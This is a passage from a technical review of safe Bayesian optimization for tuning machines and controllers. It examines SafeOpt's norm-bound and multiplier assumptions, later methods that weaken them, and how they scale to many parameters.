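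The assumption about the RKHS is often defended with the mild claim that some function in that space is close to the true one. This holds for many common kernels. Given any continuous function on a closed and bounded range, and any tolerance, their RKHS contains a function that stays within that tolerance of it everywhere. Tokmak and colleagues call the assumption generally unrestrictive for this reason.

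The guarantee requires the true function itself to lie in the RKHS and have a norm of at most B, which is a much stronger claim than that some function in the RKHS approximates it. Suppose in the running example that a motor stalls at a certain setting, so that f drops from 1 at one grid point to −1 at the next. A function in the RKHS can approximate this drop to within 0.1, but it has to fall by at least 1.8 over a distance of 0.01, which requires a norm of at least 36. A user who chose B = 2 because such an approximation exists would set the bound too low by a factor of at least 18.

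The proof also does not apply when f is only close to a function in the RKHS, because the measurements then contain a systematic error and the proof allows only noise that averages to zero. Researchers have studied Bayesian optimization with this kind of mismatch, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that the resulting methods may try unsafe inputs.

Membership in the RKHS also depends on the lengthscale. The function in the running example has a norm just under 2 with a lengthscale of 0.2. On a continuous range, it has no finite norm once the assumed lengthscale exceeds about 0.28. On the grid the norm is always finite, but with a lengthscale of 0.4 the values at the two hilltops and the bottom of the valley are enough to show that it is at least 3.7. The user who doubled the lengthscale but left the norm bound at 2 has therefore also made that bound invalid.

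Opinions differ on how serious a limitation membership is. In their short paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe call membership harmless in most cases and regard the known norm bound as the severe limitation. The longer 2024 paper is more guarded and calls membership itself "considerably more stringent and delicate" than that. The motor example supports the more guarded view for systems that can switch abruptly.

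### Can anyone know the norm bound?

For commonly used kernels, the RKHS norm is like an energy that penalizes rapid oscillation. This helps build intuition, but engineers still don't know the norm's value for a real function, such as the one that maps a drone's controller gains to its flight score.

Fiedler and colleagues searched the known mathematical descriptions of the norm for a way to calculate a bound. Several of them use the function's values at a finite set of inputs, but these give only a lower bound on the norm, and a safe search needs an upper bound. In the running example, the three values at the hilltops and the valley floor give a lower bound of 1.88 with the correct lengthscale. This is close to the true norm of 1.97, but a user with only those three values could not rule out a narrow dip between them that would make the norm far larger. Such calculations also need exact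 values, and real measurements are noisy.

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that no current method derives a numerical upper limit on the RKHS norm from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. They suggest that the problem received so little attention because many other kernel methods, such as support vector machines, only require that a suitable function exists in the RKHS, so the user never has to enter its norm. SafeOpt with a proven multiplier, however, uses the upper limit B to calculate which inputs are safe.

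### What happened when the intervals were wrong

Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences in two experiments. Both used functions of one variable between 0 and 1, a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of about 0.14, and functions built to have an RKHS norm of exactly 10. The noise was normal with a variance of 0.01, and the model knew both the correct lengthscale and the correct noise. (An earlier preprint gives the range as −2 to 2 but reports the same results.)

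The first experiment tested the confidence intervals without any search. For each of 100 random functions, the researchers created 10,000 data sets, each with 100 measurements at random inputs. They checked whether the band of two posterior standard deviations around the mean contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

The standard deviation of this count across functions was 3,882, larger than the average. Counts between 0 and 10,000 can vary this much only if some functions fail very often while many others rarely fail. Whether a multiplier of 2 is adequate therefore depends mostly on the user's function, which the user cannot know beforehand.

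An interval that misses the function somewhere does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so the second experiment ran SafeOpt itself. The researchers set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, which made part of the range unsafe, and supplied a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope. They then ran the algorithm 10,000 times on a function where violations were common. At least one violation occurred in 2,862 runs with a multiplier of 2. No run had a violation with a proven multiplier based on the true norm and a permitted failure probability of 1%. When the same formula used a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs had violations.

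The function was deliberately a difficult one, so 28.62% is not a typical failure rate. The paper also gives averages over 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each:

| Setting | Runs with violations, average | Runs with violations, worst function | Runs not started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
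| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

(Final performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum. The paper does not define "not started", but it presumably means that the algorithm never certified anything beyond its initial inputs.)

It is fair to single out the worst function because the guarantee covers every function that meets the assumptions. In the second row, where the norm bound is 2.5, violations occurred in 0.859% of all runs, less than the permitted 1%, but in more than one run in eight on the worst function. A researcher who looked only at the average would have accepted this wrong norm bound.

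The multiplier in that row was large. At this noise level, the formula gives 6.2 after the first trial and higher values later, more than three times the common choice of 2. A larger multiplier lowered the failure rate, but on some functions the rate stayed above the guaranteed level. Using the correct Lipschitz constant did not prevent the violations either.

These functions are artificial, and a real drone or accelerator may fail more or less often than they do. But the experiments show that a multiplier of 2 can fail badly even when the kernel, lengthscale, noise and Lipschitz constant are all correct.

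### Fixed multipliers and the argument from caution

Most applications fix the multiplier at 2 or 3, and GoSafeOpt used 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm that calculated the multiplier from a proven bound.

In the running example, Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gives a multiplier above 2.1 after the first trial, even with a norm bound B of zero and a permitted failure probability δ close to 100%. No choice of B and δ can therefore justify a multiplier of 2 for that system. A multiplier of 4 would be valid after one trial if B were below 0.3 and δ were 1%, but by the fourth trial the noise term alone would exceed 4. The formula may be stricter than necessary, so a smaller multiplier may still work, but no proof supports it.

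Stenger and colleagues partly defend fixed multipliers. They accept that these often invalidate the guarantee, but say they can still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. Results on real machines and in simulations support them. The drone flew 30 times without an unsafe setting. In the simulations, SafeOpt reached better final values on average with a multiplier of 2 than with the correct norm bound, and it got stuck far less often. For a user who can tolerate an occasional failure, a fixed multiplier may well be the better choice.

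Fiedler and colleagues largely agree with this description, concluding that SafeOpt-type algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not ensure hard safety, where any violation is unacceptable. Menn and Trimpe co-wrote both papers, which makes the agreement less surprising. Fiedler and colleagues object to using a fixed multiplier where hard safety is required. If experimenters look for a good value by trial and error, they risk the very violations they have to avoid. If they borrow a value that worked on other machines, they are assuming that the new machine resembles the old ones, which the theorem does not cover.

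A simulator could help an engineer choose the multiplier, since simulated crashes do no damage. The engineer could try several values and keep one that never led to a failure. The result would then depend on how closely the simulation matches the real machine near its limits, where simulations tend to be least reliable. This is still more transparent than setting the multiplier to 2 because earlier papers did, since it gives other engineers something specific to check.

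### Why a very large norm bound does not help

The guarantee holds for any B above the true norm, so a user who doesn't know the norm could enter a very large value. But a larger B widens every confidence interval.

In the running example, with B = 2, one trial at the seed certifies inputs up to 0.02 away by their own lower bounds. With B = 10, SafeOpt must measure the seed four times to certify its nearest neighbour on the grid, 0.31. With B = 20, it can never certify that neighbour. Even if repeated trials determined f(0.3) exactly, the standard deviation at 0.31 would remain at 0.05, because the two inputs are not perfectly correlated. The multiplier would be at least 23.7, so the interval at 0.31 would extend about 1.2 below a mean of 1.0. SafeOpt would therefore keep measuring the seed and never move to another input.

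Such a search is safe but makes no progress. Tokmak and colleagues also warn that a norm bound that is too high can stop the search too early. A finer grid would bring the nearest neighbour closer and let the search move again, but the steps would be smaller and there would be many more inputs to compute.

The simulations by Fiedler and colleagues show the same effect at much smaller errors. With exactly the right norm bound, nearly a third of the runs never started, and doubling the bound more than doubled that share. A user who doesn't know the true norm also can't tell whether a given B is two times or ten times too large.

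## Can the assumptions be weakened or learned from data?

The norm bound is the hardest input to supply, so most attempts to make SafeOpt's guarantee usable address it first. Some remove the bound from the safety rule, and others estimate it during the search. One proposal drops every assumption about f but permits a limited share of unsafe trials.

### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues take the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement noise never exceeds. After each trial it extends the safe set as follows:

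Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x in D : yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h}.

At an input already tried, f must be at least the last measurement minus the largest possible noise, and L limits how quickly f can fall with distance from that input. The rest of the algorithm is the same as SafeOpt, which uses the Gaussian process to choose among the inputs certified as safe.

The safety proof takes one line. If x joins the safe set in round t, then

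f(x) ≥ f(xₜ₋₁) − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h.

By induction from the seeds, every input in the safe set is safe. (The printed proof writes t where the rule has t − 1.) The argument involves no probability, so if L, E and the seeds are correct, no run can include an unsafe trial. It also doesn't involve the kernel or the confidence multiplier, so a wrong lengthscale can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, and the user may adjust the model during the search.

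Suppose the noise in the running example cannot exceed 0.25. With L = 10, the first measurement, which was 1, certifies every input within 0.075 of the seed, or 0.23 to 0.37 on the grid. SafeOpt certified the same inputs with the unproven multiplier of 2, but only 0.26 to 0.34 with the valid multiplier of 5.7.

The disadvantage is that LoSBO cannot average out noise. SafeOpt can repeat a trial until the interval there is narrow, while LoSBO always subtracts the full 0.25 from a single reading. If every measurement equals the true value, LoSBO stops expanding to the right at 0.42, whereas SafeOpt's reachable set with ε = 0.1 extends to 0.45. LoSBO would expand further only after an unusually high reading.

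This is also why LoSBO has no proof of full exploration. In SafeOpt, a narrow interval at an expander implies a high lower bound, which certifies the neighbour as safe, but in LoSBO it does not certify any point. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, although they found none in their tests.

Those tests used the 100 artificial functions from the previous section's last table. LoSBO had no violations and reached 90.90% of the possible improvement, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt with the correct norm bound. Only 0.018% of LoSBO's runs failed to start, compared with 30.40% of SafeOpt's. LoSBO used a multiplier of 2, which is too small for functions with a norm of 10. But its overconfident intervals only make the search bolder within the safe set. However, the tests were favourable in other ways. Each function had a single input, the noise never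 exceeded 0.01, and the researchers calculated L from the true function, which no user could do.

Any choice of the noise limit E is also a compromise in practice, because normal noise has no upper limit. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the user sets E to 0.3, a single reading is too high by more than E only 0.13% of the time, but over 100 trials the chance of at least one such reading is about 13%. Fiedler and colleagues point out a different problem: a setting just above the safety threshold is safe, but noise can push its reading below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E prevents these false alarms, because the algorithm then certifies only settings whose readings will stay above the threshold.

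Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are also usually unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. They therefore keep the norm bound and try to learn it from the data.

### Estimating the norm from invented functions

Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the norm of f. An upper bound also requires an estimate of how f behaves where it has not been measured. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) bases this estimate on thousands of generated functions that fit the measurements.

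Each invented function is a sum of, say, 100 kernel bumps. Some bumps are centred on the tried inputs, and the algorithm chooses their heights so that the function matches the measurements to within simulated noise. The other bumps have random centres and random heights between −1 and 1. The formula for finite sums of bumps then gives the norm of each function.

PACSBO assumes that the average norm of such functions is at least the norm of f. The algorithm can draw only a finite number q of them, so it adds a margin to the average it observes. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its expected value:

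w = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2q)).

The margin is 0.17 if the norms can differ by at most 10, δ is 0.1 and q is 5,000. A neural network trained on other artificial functions gives the first guess at the norm bound, and the algorithm raises that guess if it is below the average plus the margin.

The margin covers only the error from drawing too few functions. A user can make it as small as they like with more computing time, without learning anything about f. Whether the bound is valid depends on the assumption, and a little algebra shows what the assumption involves. Every invented function ρ is the sum of the simplest function s that passes through its values at the tried inputs and a remainder r that is zero at all of those inputs. The squared norms add up:

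‖ρ‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖r‖².

The norm of f splits in the same way. Apart from noise, the measurements determine s, so the assumption is in effect about the remainder, which is what f does between and beyond the tried inputs. For the invented functions, the size of the remainder depends on how many bumps and what range of heights the user chooses.

With 100 bumps and heights between −1 and 1, a typical norm before any data is about 5.8. In the paper's illustration, where f has a norm of 1, PACSBO requires a bound of at least 5.71 after five trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The five-trial figure therefore mostly reflects how the invented functions are generated. Later figures are lower because the remainder shrinks as measurements are added.

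Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if f has a very large norm, there are few trials and the range of heights is too small. In one test they deliberately set that range to 0.04 for a function with a norm of 2. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt with a norm bound of 0.4 tried unsafe inputs. But with such a small range the theorem guarantees almost nothing, so any protection has to come from the neural network's estimate. PACSBO also tuned two parameters of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced on the end of a rotating arm, in 15 trials without a failure. The paper proves only that the estimated norm is high enough under the assumption, and leaves a safety proof for the whole search to later work.

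### Treating the true norm as one more draw

The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues gives that proof and replaces the average with a ranking. It assumes that the norm of f is drawn independently from the same distribution as the norms of the invented functions.

Suppose the algorithm draws 1,000 invented functions that fit the data and sorts them by norm. If the assumption is true, the norm of f is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places. The algorithm discards roughly the 78 largest norms, so that a few extreme functions do not make the search too cautious, and uses the largest remaining norm as its bound. The probability that the norm of f exceeds this bound is about 79/1,001, or 8%. The paper's theorem limits this probability to 10%, with 99% confidence that the batch of invented functions was not unlucky.

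Combined with a confidence interval that holds with 99% probability, this guarantees that all trials in a run are safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Up to about one run in nine may therefore include a violation, even if every assumption is true. The user can demand a higher probability, but the algorithm then discards fewer of the large norms and searches more cautiously.

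(Anyone implementing the method should follow the appendix, where the algorithm keeps the smallest estimate so far. The printed pseudocode keeps the largest, and since the starting value is infinity, the estimate would stay infinite forever. Keeping the smallest makes errors permanent, because later data cannot raise an estimate that was once too low.)

The assumption that f is a draw from the user's distribution is open to question, because SafeOpt's guarantee concerns one fixed function that was not drawn from any distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they impose a prior on f and are essentially in the Bayesian setting. They reply that a fixed norm bound also restricts f in advance, and that their bound at least adapts to the data. They add that the functions they generate can have norms of up to 500.

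The reply about adapting is fair, but the figure of 500 is misleading. Reaching it would require 500 bumps of maximum height in the same place. With random centres and heights, the typical norm before any data is about 13, and a norm above 50 would almost never occur. If a machine's true norm is 50 and its early measurements look smooth, the bound will be far too low.

The paper's direct test did not cover such a case, because all the functions in it had norms below the typical value of 13. The researchers created 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and the algorithm underestimated the norm for two of them, well within the permitted 10%.

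The control experiments are more persuasive, although they do not isolate the effect of the norm estimate. The researchers trained controllers for six simulated machines, changed the simulation, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander, and then tuned up to eight correction terms. The new algorithm improved all six controllers without any violations. SafeOpt with a small norm bound often violated the constraint, which for the lander meant a crash. With a large bound, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. Some of the new algorithm's advantage came from estimating a separate norm for small regions around each trial, so that a steep region elsewhere did not widen the intervals nearby. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new algorithm ran 30 safe trials and clearly improved the controller.

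### Measuring the norm on a dense grid

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm of f without invented functions, from how the norm of the simplest fitting function rises as the measured points become denser. The squared norms add up as before, so the gap to the true squared norm is exactly the squared norm of the remainder, which is f minus the fitting function. For Matérn and similar kernels, if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, this remainder shrinks like a power of the spacing between points. This faster than usual shrinking is called superconvergence.

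The simpler of the paper's two algorithms computes the norm on a series of finer and finer grids and fits the curve

squared norm = c − c′ · (spacing)^b.

The estimate is the square root of c, the value the curve approaches at zero spacing. The other algorithm sums the expected future increases as a geometric series and is meant to give an upper limit.

Both are very accurate on smooth test functions. For sin(2πx) with one of the Matérn kernels, the true norm is 21.192, the estimate 21.190 and the upper limit 21.288. With a rougher kernel, the upper limit for the same function is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880, although the paper states that the limit was never too low. Wenzel and colleagues describe the algorithms as partly heuristic because they apply a law about ever finer grids to a finite number of points.

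The larger problem for a safe search is that the method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid over the whole range, including settings that might be unsafe. The grid has up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. Anyone who could take these measurements on a real machine would already know which settings are safe. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate, such as the paper's example of a control law for a chemical reactor. An engineer could also apply it to a simulator and use the resulting norm, with a generous margin, for the real machine, but would then have to argue that the machine's function is no rougher than the simulated one.

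### Noise that the user can simulate

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) keeps the known norm bound but relaxes the assumption about noise. SafeOpt's proven multipliers require sub-Gaussian noise. Radar readings and network delays can have more large errors than this allows, and on many machines the noise depends on the setting. Instead of sub-Gaussian noise, the method requires only a program that generates noise like the real noise.

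In each round the algorithm draws simulated noise values and takes the largest in absolute terms as a limit ē for the real noise in that round. With one function and the paper's settings, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 158 in the hundredth. It then uses the multiplier

βₜ = B + √(cₜ/λ) · √(ē₁² + … + ēₜ²),

where λ is again the model's noise variance and cₜ is a number slightly below 1 that depends on the tried inputs.

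This formula assumes the noise values could combine in the worst possible way, so repeated trials help very little. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, as in the running example, ē is typically about 0.26 in the first round. After one trial at the seed, the interval extends about 0.46 on each side of the mean, compared with 0.57 under Abbasi-Yadkori's formula. After 25 trials, it still extends about 0.32, compared with 0.12. The new interval can never become narrower than the limit on a single noise value, as is also true of LoSBO. Tokmak and colleagues prove that the search finds the best reachable value if it ends, but not that it ends after finitely many trials.

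The safety guarantee is also weaker than the theorem's wording implies. The theorem is worded for the whole run, but the paper's settings allow the noise to exceed its limit with a probability of up to 10% in each round. The guarantee is therefore closer to a limit on failures per round than to SafeOpt's limit for the whole run.

In a synthetic test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the input, the new method stayed safe while a standard safe search tried unsafe inputs. However, the standard search assumed a noise level of 0.00001, when the real noise at the middle of the range was about 10,000 times as large. It may therefore have failed more because it underestimated the noise level than because the noise was heavy-tailed. The new method also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm over 200 trials without a safety violation.

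### Replacing the norm with a sampling model

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, go further and drop the norm bound. They assume that f itself, not only its norm, is drawn from a distribution that the user can sample. Each sampled function is a weighted sum of building blocks, and the user chooses the blocks and the distribution of the random weights. The blocks can include step functions, so unlike a Lipschitz constant or a typical kernel, the model can represent a sudden jump, such as when a motor stalls.

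The algorithm draws many functions and adjusts each one as little as possible so that it fits the measurements. The interval at each input runs from the lowest to the highest value among these functions. If f is another draw from the same distribution, it will probably lie within these intervals.

With 1,000 grid points, the standard theory requires 21,338 functions for a 90% probability that the band contains f, with 99.9% confidence in that figure. Usually only a few of the functions touch the edge of the band, and leaving out the others would not change it. In the paper's example, 41 of the 21,338 functions determined the whole band. A refined theory makes it possible to start with a smaller batch, count how many functions form the edge of the band, and draw more only if too many do. The final batch had 674 functions, and the resulting band was narrower over most of the range.

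The method's guarantee applies to each trial separately, so at the paper's 90% level it permits an average of up to two unsafe trials in a run of 20. The method did better when tuning a real Furuta pendulum on a grid of 10,201 settings, where none of the 20 trials violated the limits on the two angles.

Its central assumption is stronger than that of the norm estimates, since the whole function must come from the user's distribution. Tokmak and colleagues also note that the sampled functions, once adjusted to the data, generally do not follow the Bayesian posterior. Even a user with a correct prior may therefore get intervals that do not hold with exactly the stated probability. The researchers leave robustness to a wrong model for future work. They also say that the earlier norm estimates, like this method, give guarantees that hold on average over random functions and not for the worst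 case.

### Accepting a share of unsafe trials

All of these methods try to predict whether an untried input is safe. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, change the requirement instead. Their method, Safe-BOCP, makes no assumption about the constraint function, and in return it permits a chosen share p of unsafe trials:

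(number of unsafe trials) / T ≤ p,

where T is the total number of trials. If the safety measurements are exact, this limit always holds. If they are noisy, it holds with a probability that the user selects, provided that the user knows how often large errors occur.

The method builds on online conformal prediction, a technique that corrects a model's intervals according to how often they have been wrong. In its basic form, the algorithm keeps a safety margin, which it raises by c(1 − p) after an unsafe trial and lowers by cp after a safe one. After T trials, the margin has changed by

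c × (number of unsafe trials − pT).

The margin cannot grow without limit, because once it is large enough, the algorithm can try only the seeds, which are known to be safe, and no unsafe trials occur until the margin falls. The number of unsafe trials can therefore exceed pT by at most a fixed amount, and over a long run their share falls to p or below. This bound holds however badly the Gaussian process fits, because the argument uses only the record of past failures. A poor fit does make the search inefficient.

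The guarantee does not limit how bad an unsafe trial can be. With p = 10%, 30 drone flights could include three crashes, and the first might destroy the drone. If p is so small that pT is below 1, the guarantee permits no unsafe trials, and without any assumption about f, the algorithm could only repeat the seeds. The method therefore suits problems where a failure is harmful but the search can continue. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests candidate drugs and wants few of them to cause side effects. Tolerating some failures is hard to reconcile with a strict safety requirement, but it resembles the failure budget that Marco and colleagues give their search.

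### Experience from similar tasks

Knowledge can also come from earlier optimization of similar systems. A factory that has tuned 50 motors of one type has data on how quickly their behaviour changes with the settings, and could use these data to choose the kernel and lengthscale for the next motor. This is called meta-learning. Zhang and colleagues mention one earlier method that learns a model of the constraint function this way, and report that it has no formal safety guarantee.

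The ranking argument could provide a guarantee. Suppose an engineer knows the steepest slope for each of 19 motors, and nothing distinguishes the next motor from them. The new motor is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so there is a 5% chance that its slope exceeds all the earlier ones. Reducing this to 1% would take 99 earlier motors. Like the norm estimates, this argument assumes that the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones, but here the old cases are real machines rather than invented functions. The engineer can test this assumption by leaving out one motor at a time and checking whether its slope would have been predicted from the others.

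If the earlier searches were also safe, though, they never measured the unsafe regions, where the slopes may be steepest. The new machine may also be the first with a different bearing or a longer arm, in which case data from the old machines are a poor guide.

### Which assumption is easiest to defend?

| Method | What links untried inputs to tried ones | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
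| LoSBO | Limits on slope and noise | Every trial, with certainty |
| PACSBO | Invented functions have a high enough average norm | The norm estimate only |
| Ranking of norms | The norm of f is a draw from the user's distribution | The whole run, with a chosen probability |
| Simulated noise | A known norm bound | Safety with a chosen probability, closer to a limit per trial |
| Function-based intervals | f is a draw from the user's distribution | Each trial separately |
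| Safe-BOCP | Nothing | The share of unsafe trials |

None of these methods certifies an untried input as safe without an assumption that links it to tried ones. No algorithm can, because data alone never rule out an unsafe value at an untried input. Safe-BOCP comes closest to doing without such an assumption, but it tries inputs without certifying them, counts the failures and chooses later inputs more cautiously in response.

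Limits on slope and noise are usually the easiest assumptions to defend, because engineers can discuss them in physical units and data can refute them. If two readings differ by more than the slope limit L times the distance between their settings, plus twice the noise limit, at least one of the limits is too low. No comparable check can show that a single machine's response is a typical draw from a distribution chosen for convenience.

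The slope limit is a poor choice for systems that can switch abruptly. A learned model may be easier to justify for these systems if the engineer has records from many nearly identical machines. Without such records, it is safer to keep the search away from settings where a jump is possible, even if the best setting is among them.

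## How do later methods handle many parameters, separate safe regions and changing states?

SafeOpt computes a confidence interval at every grid point in every round, so each round takes longer as the grid grows. At 50 points per axis, the grid has 2,500 points for two parameters, 125,000 for three and about 10¹⁷ for ten. A computer that processed a billion points per second would need about three years for one round with ten parameters.

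Even without the grid, certifying a large safe region piece by piece in ten dimensions would take more trials than any experimenter could run. In the running example, the first trial certifies every input within 0.079 of the seed, about 16% of the range. A ball of the same radius covers about 2% of a square with sides of length 1, and about two parts in 100 billion of a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length. A search with many parameters therefore has to skip most of the safe region or rely on a model in which one trial gives information about distant settings.

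### Expanding first and optimizing afterwards

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which tries only expanders until the safe set stops growing, then runs GP-UCB inside it. Unlike SafeOpt, StageOpt therefore never has to compare uncertainty about performance with uncertainty about safety. A doctor could also ask a patient only whether a stimulation is comfortable during the first stage, and measure how well it works in the second.

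StageOpt keeps both parts of SafeOpt's guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the first stage certifies as safe the whole region reachable at accuracy ε. By a separate theorem, also with probability at least 1 − δ, GP-UCB then comes within a chosen distance of the best value in that region. The probability that at least one of these two results fails is at most 2δ.

The simulations had only two parameters, on a 25 by 25 grid. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner, though the differences were small. The safety functions varied a tenth as much as the performance function, which may have put SafeOpt at a disadvantage if the researchers did not rescale the intervals.

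In a clinical experiment, a patient with paralysis in all four limbs took part in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks while a 32-channel electrode stimulated the spinal cord. StageOpt used the patient's preferences to choose the electrode patterns, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. StageOpt chose no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice.

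However, there was only one patient and no control condition. Ten weeks of practice may have improved the patient's grip, and later patterns would then have scored better whichever algorithm chose them. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and response do not improve over time.

### Exploring only where the optimizer wants to go

StageOpt still learns the whole reachable region, including parts that the optimizer will never use. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) shows an example in which StageOpt keeps measuring near the safety limit although the best input is already known to be safe. The paper's alternative, GoOSE, is an add-on for ordinary optimizers that don't account for safety.

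GoOSE maintains a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs. The pessimistic set contains the inputs it can certify as safe from the constraint's lower bounds and Lipschitz constant. The optimistic set contains those it could certify if the constraint equalled its upper bound minus a margin ε. The optimizer may propose any input in the optimistic set. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tries it. Otherwise, GoOSE measures the constraint at safe inputs that are informative about the proposal until it can certify the proposal or rule it out. If it rules the proposal out, the optimizer proposes another input.

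GoOSE saves trials only where the optimistic estimates beyond the edge of the safe set are lower than the best value already found. In the running example, with a multiplier of 2, GP-UCB's optimistic estimate is near 2 far from all trials, well above the 1.16 at the top of the left hill. GP-UCB would keep proposing inputs on the far side of the valley, and GoOSE would have to learn the valley's edge accurately before it could rule them out. Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE takes only safe actions with high probability, and report that it needed far less data than earlier methods.

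### Searching along lines

LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids the large grid by searching one line at a time. It can use 50 candidates per line whether the space has two dimensions or a hundred. The safety proof still holds because the model uses all earlier trials and every candidate has to pass the safety test. SafeOpt's proof of full exploration no longer applies, because it requires the algorithm to consider every expander, not only those on the current line.

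The choice of lines matters when parameters depend on each other. Suppose two gains are safe only when they differ by at most 0.1, so the safe region is a narrow diagonal strip. A search along the axes can change one gain by at most 0.2 before adjusting the other, so it needs about ten searches to get from (0, 0) to (1, 1), while a single search along the diagonal could get there.

LineBO also needs many trials. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* that it is usually applied to problems with 10 to 100 parameters, and that its published runs took 400 to 1,000 trials. This is practical at SwissFEL, which allows one or two trials per second. But 1,000 trials would take three and a half days of continuous running on a motor that needs five minutes per test.

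### Choosing trials by what they reveal

SafeOpt uses the width of the interval at an input to judge how useful a trial there would be. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* instead calculates how much a trial at x would reveal about whether another input z is safe. If p is the probability that z is unsafe, the uncertainty about its safety is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is highest, at 0.69, when p is one half, and falls to zero when the answer is certain. The value of a trial at x is the average reduction in H over the trial's possible results. Replacing H with a close approximation gives a formula for this average.

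In the running example, a second trial at 0.39 would be on the edge of the area that the inputs' own lower bounds certify as safe with a multiplier of 2. By the paper's formula, it would reduce the uncertainty about 0.50 by 0.28 and about 0.55 by 0.23, but about 0.90 by only 0.001, because 0.39 and 0.90 are almost unrelated. There is little left to learn about 0.40, which is probably safe and has an H of only 0.15. The trial is therefore most useful for learning about inputs some distance outside the safe set.

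The algorithm looks for the most informative pair, with x inside the safe set and z anywhere. It also calculates how much each trial would reveal about the best safe value, and runs whichever trial has the larger information gain. It needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant. However, each round requires a search over x and z together, so a problem with 10 parameters involves a search over 20 unknowns.

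The method performed about as well as SafeOpt in tests with two parameters and clearly better in tests with four and six, where the noise was stronger in one half of the space than in the other. SafeOpt-type rules ignore this difference when choosing a trial, while the information formula favours places where measurements are more reliable. For these larger problems, the researchers also restricted each search to a random line, as LineBO does. The safety guarantee holds without a grid, but they prove full exploration only for a finite set of inputs.

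### Using the Lipschitz rule without a grid

Fiedler and colleagues developed LoS-GP-UCB from their Lipschitz-only safety rule, under which each measurement gives a ball of safe inputs around the input tried. The safe set is a collection of these balls, so the algorithm can store it as a list of centres and radii. It then uses a standard numerical optimizer to search for the highest GP-UCB value inside the balls.

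It was tested in up to ten dimensions. It has the same safety guarantee as LoSBO but doesn't use expanders, so it can get stuck for the same reason as SAFE-UCB.

### Assuming that effects add up

A model that assumes more structure can predict performance farther from past trials. Suppose performance is a sum of unknown functions, one for each parameter. Three trials return 1.0 at (0.3, 0.3), 0.8 at (0.5, 0.3) and 0.7 at (0.3, 0.5). Changing the first parameter lowered performance by 0.2 and changing the second lowered it by 0.3, so the value at (0.5, 0.5) must be 0.5, which the model can infer without a trial there. An additive kernel makes this assumption by adding kernels that each depend on one parameter.

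This inference is dangerous if the parameters interact. Two controller gains may each be harmless when raised alone but make a motor unstable when raised together, and an additive model could certify the combination as safe. Wang and colleagues therefore include products of the one-parameter kernels for every pair, triple and larger group of parameters, for a total of 63 terms with six parameters. The model can then represent interactions, although it learns more slowly about those that involve many parameters.

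Wang and colleagues regard the computation these terms require as a barrier in very high dimensions. However, if all the terms have equal weight, their sum equals (1 + z₁)(1 + z₂) … (1 + z_d) − 1, where zᵢ is the kernel for parameter i, which is quick to compute. Choosing good lengthscales for a hundred parameters would still be difficult.

The SafeCtrlBO algorithm also replaces the expander test. At first, it tries the most uncertain input on the boundary of the safe set, where a lower bound equals the threshold. It later switches to GP-UCB. On the motor described below, this reduced computing time per trial from about 48 seconds to 28.

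The simulations had two, six and ten parameters, with 100 runs each. None of the safe methods violated the threshold. An ordinary optimizer for many parameters that ignored the threshold violated it in about 7% of trials with two parameters, 19% with six and 63% with ten. The three simulations used different functions and thresholds, so the rise is not due to the number of parameters alone.
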